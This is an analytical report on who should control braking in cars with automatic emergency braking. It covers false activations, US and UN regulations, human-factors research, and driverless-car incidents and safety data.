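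Lewie Pugh is executive vice president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents independent truckers in the United States. He told a House committee in 2024 that a technology that works well on a car may not work well on a truck, because every load differs in weight and in how it moves. Liquid shifts in a tanker, for instance, so its driver has to stop it differently from a trailer full of paper towels. *NHTSA*, an article in OOIDA's magazine, Land Line, reports his remarks. Truckers also complained to regulators of false activations. Pugh's point is a reason for caution about requiring automatic emergency braking on trucks. It supports driver authority only indirectly, since a manufacturer could in principle address it with a system that measures the load.

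### VERN's advice to switch off

The Dutch owner-drivers' association VERN (Verenigde Eigen Rijders Nederland) goes further. BRAIBE quotes its chairman, who called adaptive cruise control *levensgevaarlijk* (deadly dangerous) because motorists drive thoughtlessly around trucks. He cited two truckers killed within a week and many cases of trucks braking suddenly after a car cut in, and he wanted to protest to the ministry.

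Miller (2025), in *Netherlands Drivers Association Advocates for Temporary Deactivation of ADAS*, a post on a freight company's blog, describes VERN's September 2025 advice as turning off adaptive cruise control for a while in heavy merging or bumper-to-bumper traffic. By August 2026 the Hungarian news site Infostart was reporting that VERN advised drivers to switch off "safety systems" temporarily in chaotic traffic or when vehicles merge suddenly. This broader wording could include emergency braking, and turning that off carries very different risks from turning off adaptive cruise control. The difference may reflect a change in VERN's position or just a loose retelling.

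According to Infostart, VERN reasons that AEB may respond correctly in technical terms and still clash with the judgement of an experienced driver, who would often brake more gently. BRAIBE, which wrote its analysis for VERN, accepts part of this. It cites research in which truckers seldom braked fully before a crash, while a strong AEB system can decelerate a truck at 8.0 metres per second squared. But it rejects the chairman's main claim. The other fatal crashes it looked at had no reported link to cruise control, and it argues that AEB, not cruise control, is designed to stop a truck abruptly.

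The case that most alarmed Dutch truckers is also weak evidence for VERN. In March 2025 a trucker died near the Benelux tunnel when his load of concrete pipes shot forward during an emergency stop and knocked the cab off the chassis. BRAIBE blames the way the load was secured, because the standard requires the securing to withstand 0.8 g (7.85 m/s²), almost as much as the strongest automatic braking. It also says that AEB started the stop, but the witnesses it cites said only that the driver had to brake for a car. Police arrested the car's driver on suspicion of involvement. If the car did brake deliberately in front of the truck, as witnesses suspected, the hazard was real and the case is not evidence about false braking.

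VERN's concern about merging traffic is easier to support. *Noodrem vrachtwagen*, an article in the Dutch motoring association's magazine *ANWB Kampioen*, warns motorists that merging too tightly can push a truck into emergency braking, and that a loaded truck needs 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h. BRAIBE told VERN to drop any call for a ban but agreed that driving manually may be safer than using cruise control in crowded, unpredictable traffic. The narrow version of VERN's advice is therefore reasonable. A trucker who turns off cruise control near a busy junction but leaves AEB on loses some comfort and avoids most of the needless slowing.

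### Human-centred automation

The idea has a longer history in aviation. Charles Billings, a physician who studied flight safety at NASA, set it out in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He argued that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears the final responsibility for a flight. To command, the pilot must be involved, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. Automation must therefore be predictable and easy for the pilot to monitor. It must also show the pilot what it is set to do and have a way to detect what the pilot intends.

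By these standards, Tesla's traffic-light feature does fairly well. The screen showed Nelson the object that the software had wrongly detected, and the red line marks where the car is set to stop. Emergency braking does worse, since the driver may get only a brief alert before the brakes come on. Under Billings's principles, an override pedal is not enough, because drivers also need to know why the braking began to decide well whether to cancel it.

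Airbus built airliners whose computers keep the pilot within fixed limits, while Boeing designed the 777 so that a pilot could exceed the limits by using more force. Jaguar's AEB is closer to Boeing's approach because the car acts first but gives way to a deliberate effort by the driver. The comparison with pilots is limited, though, because airlines train and test their pilots regularly, and a pilot at cruising height often has minutes to work out a problem. VERN can still cite its members' professional experience, which most motorists lack.

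### Cancelling a true alarm

The main objection is that a driver who can override the brakes when the car misidentifies an object can also override them by mistake when the danger is real.

How sure should the driver be? Call the harm from braking for nothing *F* and the harm from failing to brake for a real hazard *H*. Overriding makes sense only if the chance that the alarm is false is greater than:

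*H* ÷ (*H* + *F*)

If hitting a real hazard is 20 times as bad as braking for nothing, the driver needs to be more than 95% sure that there is no hazard before overriding the brakes. Nelson could easily be that sure about the moon, but someone whose car brakes on an unlit road with nothing visible ahead probably could not. A lorry close behind makes needless braking more dangerous, and if hitting a real hazard is then only four times as bad, the threshold drops to 80%. The ratios are invented, but they show why the driver's knowledge of the traffic behind matters even when the view ahead is uncertain.

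Drivers also press pedals by mistake. If pressing the accelerator were enough to override the system, a driver who panicked and hit it instead of the brake would cancel the braking just when it was needed. Requiring a steering movement as well, as Jaguar describes, makes an accidental override less likely but also slows a deliberate one.

Defenders reply that a momentary override leaves the system on for the next hazard. This is a good answer to the worry about lasting loss of protection, but it does not help with the current hazard, and drivers override exactly when the system has detected one.

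Many drivers go beyond momentary overrides and turn systems off. *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (ETSC, 2026) reports a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 truckers, 59% of whom did not use their assistance systems continuously. Lane keeping was turned off by 56%, adaptive cruise control by 15% and emergency braking by only 5%. Trans.info reported that almost 80% considered the systems useful, but about 53% felt bothered or distracted by warnings, interventions or false alarms. An easy override might keep some of these drivers from turning the systems off, though the survey didn't test that.

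The case for an off switch also weakens as the systems improve. The German Federal Highway Research Institute's *Lkw-Notbremsassistenzsysteme* reviewed the roughly ten-year-old requirements for emergency braking in trucks and concluded that those on switching it off no longer matched the state of the art. An accelerator override is easier to defend, because a driver who never gets a false alarm has no reason to use it and loses no protection by having it.

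## The view that the car should keep control in an emergency

A driver needs a second or more to override a car, and in an emergency there may not be that long. This is the main reason for letting a car brake without the driver's approval. A stronger version of the view would also prevent the driver from cancelling the braking once it has begun. The shortage of time is a good argument for automatic braking, but a much weaker one for this further restriction.

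### Too little time to ask

Suppose a car is heading for a stopped car at 50 mph, or 22.35 metres per second. On a dry road, good brakes and tyres can slow it at about 0.9 g, or 8.83 metres per second squared. To stop just short, the car must begin full braking at this distance:

distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 22.35² ÷ (2 × 8.83) ≈ 28 m

At that point the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is 1.3 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to decide would hit the stopped car first. To get an answer in time, the system would have to prompt the driver about 62 metres from the stopped car. Many drivers would brake from there without a prompt, and the system would have to prompt them about many objects that turned out to be harmless.

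If full braking starts even half a second late, the car hits the stopped car at 31 mph instead of stopping short of it.

| Speed towards a stopped car | Distance at which full braking must start | Time to collision at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7 m | 0.6 s |
| 50 mph | 28 m | 1.3 s |
| 62 mph | 44 m | 1.6 s |
| 90 mph | 92 m | 2.3 s |

At higher speeds, the software must decide earlier and from further away whether to brake. At 25 mph it can keep checking an object until the object is 7 metres ahead, but at 90 mph it must decide at 92 metres, where a camera captures less detail.

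All of this concerns permission given in advance. A driver can also cancel the braking after it starts, but by then most of the slowing has happened. After 1.5 seconds of full braking from 50 mph, the car is doing 20 mph and would stop in about 5 metres. If the stopped car ahead is real, a driver who releases the brakes at that point hits it at 20 mph. If it isn't, the driver behind has already had to cope with a 30 mph drop, and cancelling only saves that driver from having to react to a complete stop in a live lane.

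The calculation also assumes that the driver starts thinking only when the car reacts. Nelson had already been watching the moon for some time and did not need 1.5 seconds to identify it.

### When a machine may act without consent

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use a simple probability model to make the case for automatic braking. They use the term *machine-initiated trading of authority* for cases where the machine temporarily takes control because it judges that it should, without a human telling it to. This conflicts with Billings's principle that the human must be in command, but they argue that safety may require it even in a system designed around the human.

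In their model the traffic is either safe or unsafe, and the driver is either braking or not. The computer first assesses the traffic. If it classifies the traffic as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it helps only if it detects no braking. It can be wrong at both steps. The help is either a warning or automatic braking. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance of preventing a crash when the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing is:

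with a warning: *D* × *N* × *R*

with automatic braking: *D* × *N*

*D* is the chance that the computer recognises the danger, *N* the chance that it detects that the driver is not braking, and *R* the chance that the driver responds effectively to the warning. Since *R* can't be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many crashes as a warning. If we use invented values of 95% for *D*, 99% for *N* and 70% for *R*, a warning prevents 66% of these crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%.

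That main result holds even when the computer makes mistakes, but it is narrower than it looks. In safe traffic, a needless warning is as likely as needless braking, though the braking may get the car hit from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this, but their formulas don't include the size of the harm.

The basic result leaves out how often the car is wrong, but this is fairly easy to add. On the figures above, automatic braking prevents 28 more crashes than a warning for every 100 emergencies in which the driver does nothing. If a crash is 20 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, braking does less harm overall as long as there are fewer than about 5.6 needless stops for each such emergency. If a crash is only four times as bad, the limit is about 1.1. These limits ignore the annoyance of false warnings. Whether a car should brake without the driver's consent therefore depends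 partly on how often it is wrong.

In the model, automatic braking does have one advantage over warnings in dealing with false alarms. The computer can reduce false alarms by collecting more information and deciding as late as possible. A late warning leaves the driver too little time to respond, but automatic brakes do not have to wait for the driver to react.

The model supports machine control less strongly when the machine would have to block something the driver is doing. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. With *hard protection*, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. With *soft protection*, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it. Hard protection prevents more crashes, for the same reason that braking prevents more than a warning does. But if the computer is wrong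 and the lane is clear, hard protection stops the driver from making a safe lane change.

In earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine act when they have failed to, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing something they want to do. This is a conjecture from one set of experiments, and acceptance might be even lower if the computer sometimes made mistakes.

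They propose letting the driver take back authority over braking as well as steering. The theory most often useful to defenders of automatic control therefore leads to a design close to Jaguar's, in which the car brakes without the driver's approval but the driver can cancel the braking.

### What the US standard requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) is the fullest attempt to turn this view into law. It covers new cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds and is aimed at crashes in which drivers brake too weakly or not at all. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year.

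Most new cars already had automatic emergency braking (AEB). Twenty manufacturers had promised in 2016 to make a low-speed version standard, and about 90% of the light vehicles they built in 2022 had some form of it. But most deaths and injuries occur at speeds above 25 mph, which that promise did not cover.

The first of the standard's two speed requirements sets the range of speeds at which the system must work. NHTSA (2024) explained in its reply to carmakers' petitions that, at any speed between 6 and 90 mph, the car must warn the driver and brake automatically when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent. For pedestrians, the upper limit is 45 mph.

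The second requirement is that the car must not touch the target in track tests at up to 62 mph. In the fastest tests, a robot presses the brake pedal to simulate a driver who brakes too gently. Tests without this braking go up to 50 mph, so the hardest of them is close to the example at the start of this section. Between 62 and 90 mph the car has to brake but doesn't have to avoid the crash. The pedestrian tests include darkness, because 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark.

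The car must also tell the driver when AEB has a fault or when a blocked sensor brings the system's performance below the standard. This warning helps when equipment is broken or dirty, but not when a working camera misidentifies a shadow.

### Switching off and steering away

FMVSS 127 does not allow manufacturers to fit a control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off. Carmakers asked for one, and NHTSA refused, saying the standard already dealt with their concerns. The standard does let the system switch itself off in certain situations.

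The ban still allows a momentary override like Jaguar's, because an accelerator pedal has another purpose. But an owner whose car keeps braking for the same bridge would have no button to turn the system off, and would have to override it every time or wait for a repair. Toyota's owners were better off in 2015, when dealers could disable the faulty system until a fix was ready.

UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and Japan apply to cars and light vans, lets the driver interrupt automatic emergency braking by a deliberate action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or using the indicator. It also permits an off switch, as long as switching off takes at least two deliberate actions and the system comes back on the next time the driver starts the car.

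| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling one intervention | Leaves the means to the manufacturer | Provides for it, by a deliberate action |
| Dedicated off switch | Forbidden | Permitted, with at least two actions to use it |
| After a restart | No dedicated switch to reset | AEB is on again |

The UN approach seems better suited to false braking because it ensures that drivers can cancel a single mistake and limits how long a frustrated driver can go without automatic emergency braking (AEB). The US ban on switching off AEB prevents lasting loss of protection more reliably, but it does not guarantee that drivers can cancel a single false alarm.

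Steering is the hardest case for this view. Carmakers objected that braking at high speed can take away a safer option from a driver who is about to swerve. But NHTSA says the standard is meant for drivers who have not braked enough, and many of them have not noticed the danger, so they are not about to swerve either. This is a reasonable answer for distracted drivers, but not for an alert driver who has chosen to steer. The standard does not specify what AEB must do in that case. A manufacturer may release the brakes when the driver turns the wheel or keep braking, so two compliant cars could behave quite differently in the same swerve.

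### Two tests for false braking

FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false activation, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles. The car passes each test if the automatic brakes add no more than 0.25 g of deceleration.

These are sensible choices. The plate is a flat piece of metal in the road, much like the bridge gap that Toyota's radar mistook for a vehicle. The gap between vehicles tests whether the software can distinguish an object beside the lane from one in it.

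The pass mark is fairly generous, though. A car that braked for the plate at just under 0.25 g for 1.5 seconds would lose 8 mph and still pass. The two scenarios also cover very few causes of false braking. Neither includes an overpass shadow or a guardrail on a bend, which American truckers named as triggers in comments reported by Land Line. A car could also pass both tests and still brake falsely once every few thousand miles on real roads, because a short drive on a track can't measure such a rare event.

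NHTSA kept the track tests after considering alternatives that might have done more, including documentation of the manufacturer's design process and a requirement to store data. Data from real activations would have been especially useful because it could cover objects that nobody thought to put on a track.

FMVSS 127 would not have covered Nelson's moon in any case, since his car slowed under cruise control.

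### Whether strict tests make cars brake too early

The most serious objection to the no-contact requirement is that it could cause false braking. To ensure that its cars never touch the target, a manufacturer has to set them to brake earlier. Earlier braking decisions are based on less information and involve more objects that would have turned out to be harmless.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed to variation in when the brakes come on. In NHTSA's tests of three vehicles at 10 to 25 mph, the time to collision at which braking began varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car travelling at 25 mph that brakes 0.15 seconds too late to stop in time hits the target at 12 mph. To pass every time, the manufacturer has to allow for the slowest response, so on most runs the car will brake earlier than it needs to.

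The alliance also complained about a test in which two cars travel at 50 mph, as little as 12 metres apart, and the front one brakes. If the front car brakes at 0.5 g, the car behind must be braking at 0.9 g within about 1.5 seconds of the front car starting to slow. In that time, the software must detect the change, identify the need to brake and build up the brake pressure.

Carmakers asked for the rules to allow contact at up to 6 mph and to let a car pass on, for example, five runs out of seven. Allowing contact would do little to reduce early braking. From 50 mph, hitting the target at 6 mph instead of stopping short of it reduces the braking distance by less than half a metre, so the car could start braking only about 0.02 seconds later. Allowing failed runs would help more, because manufacturers could design for a typical response instead of the slowest. The alliance also requested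 a lower top speed, which would help more than allowing contact. Cutting it from 50 to 43.5 mph in the test without driver braking would let the car wait about 0.17 seconds longer.

High speed also makes some correct braking feel like a false alarm. In the earlier example of a 2-metre swerve, the driver could start steering as late as 0.9 seconds before impact at any speed. The last chance to brake comes earlier as speed rises, and above about 35 mph it comes before the last chance to steer. A car that must avoid contact therefore has to brake while an alert driver may still be planning to steer round the obstacle, so it brakes for a real hazard that the driver didn't need help to avoid. This is a stronger argument against high test speeds than against the no-contact rule.

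NHTSA rejected both concessions in November 2024. It said that one vehicle had met the requirements in testing without being designed to, and that it cost less than the market average. The alliance pointed out that even this car made contact on at least one run in the most demanding condition. NHTSA also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, of cars approaching a stationary vehicle at 43.5 mph. The share of cars that avoided a collision on every run rose from 10% for the 2023 model year to 56% for 2024. The agency added that the law allows it to set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, and that a standard can be practicable even if no current car meets every part of it.

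On timing, NHTSA answered that the standard does not dictate when or how hard a car must brake, only that it must not touch the target. In practice, that requirement limits how late a car can brake, because a car with 0.9 g brakes can't stop from 50 mph if it starts later than 1.3 seconds before impact. The rapid improvement in test results is a better reply, since better sensors can reduce both missed hazards and false braking. But those results measure only how often cars avoided the target, not whether the improved cars also braked more often for nothing, which is the carmakers' concern.

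### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The carmakers' alliance, which went to court in January 2025, considers it unrealistic to require cars to stop without contact from up to 62 mph (Shepardson, 2025, *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*). Three days after the filing, the new Trump administration ordered a review of recent rules, and that February the court put the case on hold at the government's request (National Law Review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). No judge has yet ruled on whether the standard is practicable. By September 2025, NHTSA was planning to give manufacturers two more years.

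NHTSA formally proposed a two-year extension of its automatic emergency braking mandate on 24 November 2026. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives the proposed dates as September 2031 for major manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones, instead of 2029 and 2030. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule, although the title and some news coverage describe the extension as settled.

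NHTSA cited preliminary tests of 2025 models as evidence that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In those tests, cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In the notice, as quoted by Land Line, the agency wrote that it was uncertain whether manufacturers could comply in time and worried that it might have to keep noncompliant cars off the market. Two years earlier, it had called compliance by 2029 practicable.

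The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group said the decision was especially puzzling because the government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The comparison is a fair criticism of the government's priorities, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary cars are ready, since driverless cars often carry more sensors.

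The test results that led to the delay were about missed hazards, not false braking. Cars that fail to stop in the dark may need better sensors, but a manufacturer could also pass the tests by making the existing ones trigger the brakes more readily. NHTSA has asked the public and the industry for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, and for evidence on whether manufacturers can meet the standard. Comments are due within 60 days of the proposal's publication in the Federal Register.

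## The view that safety should never depend on a human takeover

Letting the driver cancel the brakes and letting the car brake without asking both assume that someone is behind the wheel and watching, which some engineers consider the real weakness. They think a car that is safe only if a person steps in at the right moment isn't ready for the road, and that its makers should design it to stay safe even if nobody steps in.

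### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument predates self-driving cars. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She noticed that designers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, and then leave those operators every task the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators' job is then mostly to watch the plant and take over when something goes wrong.

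Monitoring an automated system makes people worse at taking over from it. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has monitored a plant for months may overcorrect and make it swing around its target. Yet operators have to take over just when something is wrong with the plant and controlling it takes more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators of manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

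Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions in real time and can at best judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge's argument fits cars imperfectly. More happens on a road than on a dial, most motorists still do some of their own driving, and Nelson needed no special knowledge to see that the moon was not a traffic light. The argument applies best to rare errors. Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human to step in, might require the most operator training, but motorists seldom get any.

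She expected people to remain part of the system, and recommended better alarms and regular practice on simulators. But where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wanted the system to shut itself down. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

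Supporters of driverless cars are in effect following that last piece of advice. It works better at low speeds. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared from 25 mph stops in 21 metres, usually without much trouble for anyone. From 65 mph it needs 141 metres and ends up stationary in fast traffic. That is closer to Bainbridge's example of an aircraft, which can't switch off in the air and so needs someone or something to stabilise it.

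### Google's commuters

Google's self-driving project, which later became the driverless-taxi company Waymo, reached a similar conclusion by watching colleagues use its system. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) is the project's first-hand account. In the autumn of 2012, the team lent Lexus cars to volunteers from elsewhere in Google for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time, and they knew a camera was recording them.

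They liked it, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they also stopped watching the road. One man was travelling at 65 mph, or 145 metres every five seconds, when he turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

The Google team considered features to keep drivers engaged, and knew of studies in which people took five to 17 seconds to resume control. It decided instead to build a car that needed no human intervention, partly because such a car could also carry people who can't drive. Astro Teller, who ran the Google laboratory behind the project, told the Wall Street Journal that "humans cannot be a backup system for the computer", as quoted in *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* on the blog Afflictor.

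Google's trial is thin evidence. The company did not say how many volunteers there were or how often they looked away, and it published the story when it was already committed to driverless cars. By Teller's account the cars performed flawlessly, so the trial showed only that people stop watching, not how they cope when they have to act. Still, the volunteers were employees who knew that the technology was unfinished and that someone might review the video. If they stopped watching within weeks, ordinary owners would probably do no better.

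### The German rule against abrupt handovers

In Germany the idea became an ethical principle. The transport minister appointed a commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules. One requires manufacturers to design highly automated cars so that an abrupt emergency handover to the driver is virtually never necessary. Another requires a car in an emergency to reach a "safe condition" without human help.

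The commission's rule on handovers is narrower than Google's position because it concerns only abrupt ones. A car could still ask a driver to take over with plenty of notice, and the commission accepted systems in which the driver can overrule the car. It objected to designs that are safe only if the driver reacts at once. The commission's rules are recommendations to legislators and manufacturers, not law, and they do not cover a Level 2 car like Nelson's.

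### What takes the driver's place

The operator of a driverless car does much of the driver's former safety work in advance by limiting where the car goes. The German commission describes such limits in terms of road type, speed range and environmental conditions. Waymo carried no passengers on California freeways until November 2025, and in May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. A limited area is also easier to map in detail, so the software can check a doubtful traffic light against the map. But these limits can't exclude everything the software might misidentify, such as the moon.

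In an ordinary car, the driver can brake if automatic braking fails. A driverless car needs a backup system for braking and steering, with its own power and computer. This redundancy protects against breakdowns but does less to prevent misreadings, because two identical computers running the same software would both mistake the moon for a light. In the analysis that Hanselaar and colleagues cite, design limits far outnumbered faults, so duplicate parts address the smaller problem. Sensors of different kinds help more. Waymo's cars combine lidar, radar and cameras, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, and lidar would detect nothing solid where the light appeared to be.

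When the car can't continue, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The software checks which systems still work and picks the safest stopping place the car can reach with them. That might be a side street or the shoulder if the steering and sensors are sound, or the car's own lane if they aren't. The car then slows, stops, holds its brakes and alerts its operator.

Even when a stop is meant to keep risk "minimal", a car that stops in its lane on a freeway endangers the people behind it, just as false braking does. Stopped cars can also block other road users. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that robotaxis repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. The German commission thought an agreed definition of a safe condition was desirable but did not write one.

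The manoeuvre also has the same weakness as a takeover request, since nothing triggers either when the car misreads a scene with high confidence.

### Advising a car and driving it from a distance

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, describes driverless cars as "highly automated" rather than autonomous, because remote staff can help when a car runs into problems. Whether this help amounts to a human takeover depends on what the staff do. SAE's definitions distinguish remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice to a car that is driving itself, from remote driving, in which a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

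Suppose a car meets a row of cones across its lane and cannot tell which way they are directing traffic.

| Step | Remote advice | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car slows or stops by itself and sends images with a question, such as whether the left lane is open | The car or its operator hands control to a distant driver, who watches live video |
| 2 | An adviser studies the scene and answers, or suggests a path | The driver sends continuous steering and braking commands |
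| 3 | The software checks the advice against its own sensors and plans the movement | The car carries out the commands |
| 4 | If a pedestrian steps out, the car brakes by itself | If a pedestrian steps out, the driver must see it on the video and brake |
| If the connection fails | The car waits, or finishes a minimal risk manoeuvre | The car loses its driver and must bring itself to a stop |

In remote driving at 65 mph, the car travels another 7 metres during a quarter-second delay, before the driver's reaction time begins. An adviser can safely take much longer if the car is waiting in a sensible place. Advisers also make mistakes and, like Bainbridge's operators, haven't been following the situation before they are asked for help, but they usually don't have to prevent a crash within a second.

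Advice would not have prevented the false braking for the moon in Nelson's case. A car slowing from 64 mph at 3 metres per second squared stops in under ten seconds, and an adviser might need that long just to open the images and answer. Advice only shortens the time a car spends stopped in the road for no reason, and the car might never request it if its software classified the light with high confidence.

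### Leaving out the brake pedal

A car that no human is expected to take over may not need a brake pedal. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that a human will never drive. The current US brake standard dates from 1995 and was written for drivers who brake with a foot pedal. The proposal, announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, would keep the existing stopping distances and still require the pedal in automated cars that have manual controls.

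Part of the case is that the brake pedal could be dangerous. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that a passenger could press it by accident or on purpose and interfere with the automated driving. A child could do it, or someone stretching their legs. On a freeway, the result would be much like false braking, except that the passenger would cause it. The proposal would also require onboard systems to command the brakes, which would rule out a car that brakes only on a signal from outside.

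The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents licensing and enforcement officials, objected. AAMVA (2026) wants to keep manual brakes for passengers and for emergency crews, who sometimes have to deal with a car that no longer works. It also wants NHTSA to decide, before removing the pedal, how a passenger can stop the car. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the agency has so far declined to take a position on that or on how the car should respond to a passenger's request to stop.

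AAMVA has the stronger argument here. A stop button that makes the car pull over at the next safe place would address much of the worry about interference while giving passengers some control, but the proposal doesn't require one. Neither a stop button nor a brake pedal would help with false braking. Nobody proposes giving passengers an accelerator, so they would have no way to make the car move again if it stopped because it misidentified the moon.

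### When nobody aboard can correct the car

The obvious objection is that driverless cars also misread scenes, and the people inside can then only watch. Two incidents in California in November 2026 are strong evidence for this. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage in which an officer had to override the car from outside, at some personal risk, by swerving in front of it to slow it down.

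On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stressed that nobody was hurt and no cars collided on Route 101. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company then suspended driverless freeway rides in every market.

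Waymo had done the same in May after similar incidents, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Elliot Slade, a passenger that spring, told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that he could see construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance when his car sped up. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway for a residential street.

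These cars missed hazards rather than braking falsely, and such cases are the hardest for this view. The danger was plain to an untrained passenger, and a driver with a brake pedal could have stopped the car. Cars running the same software also make the same mistakes. Three of them entered the same closure on the same day, whereas three human drivers would probably not all have misread it.

Defenders can reply that a design with a driver on call would produce a few drivers like Slade but many like the man with the laptop. They can also say that the ban is a correction that covers every Waymo car in the state. But it came late. The DMV found that cars were still entering construction zones after Waymo's fixes in response to the May incidents. Waymo is now testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which for now restores the human backup that Google gave up on.

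### What Waymo's safety record compares

Waymo contrasts these incidents with its overall safety record. Through June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Sataua reported. Waymo's safety page lists 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, those rates amount to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo's cars and about 1,023 for human drivers.

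The human rate is adjusted upward because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. Empty cars make the injury figures look somewhat better because they have no occupants to hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in covering a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). That study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not they caused an injury. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) put Waymo's rate 68% below that of human drivers. It covered about 50 million miles up to 2024, and Austin, where Waymo was still testing, was an exception.

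There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do on the city streets where the cars operate. The German commission would license automated driving only if it promised less harm than human driving, and Waymo appears to meet that condition on those streets. But Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% is no answer to California's concern. When freeway rides began, Waymo's engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, told Baron that freeway crashes are more severe and that roadworks and police activity can differ from those on city streets. Reimer adds that the software keeps changing, so many of the miles were driven with versions no longer in use.

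The comparison also doesn't test this view, because Waymo measures its cars against all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. A test of whether a human backup helps would compare the same car on the same roads with and without an attentive person able to override it.

The figure most relevant to false braking is for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 of these with injuries, 48% fewer than the estimate of 169 for human drivers. This is the smallest reduction for any type of injury crash on which Waymo gives a percentage, and rear-end crashes make up about half of its total. Waymo does not separate crashes in which its car was hit from behind from those in which its car hit another vehicle, or count how many of its cars had braked for nothing. Many of these crashes may be inattentive drivers running into a robotaxi at a red light.

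## The view that control should be shared or handed over in stages

The three views so far put either the driver or the car in charge at any given moment. Some engineers think the two could instead act on the controls together, or that control could pass between them in steps, with enough warning for the driver to get ready. The idea of sharing control comes mainly from university laboratories, while handover in steps is already part of UN vehicle regulations.

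### Sharing the steering wheel

Most cars trade control between the driver and the system, so only one steers at a time, and a button, pedal or firm turn of the wheel switches between them. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* distinguishes this from shared control, in which both act at once. *A topology of shared control systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) limits the term "shared control" to tasks that either the person or the machine could do alone in ideal conditions.

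In *haptic* shared control, driver and system work through touch. A motor adds a turning force to the steering wheel, so the driver feels where the system is steering, and the system measures how hard the driver pushes back. A simple version works like a spring:

added torque = stiffness × (angle the system is aiming for − actual angle)

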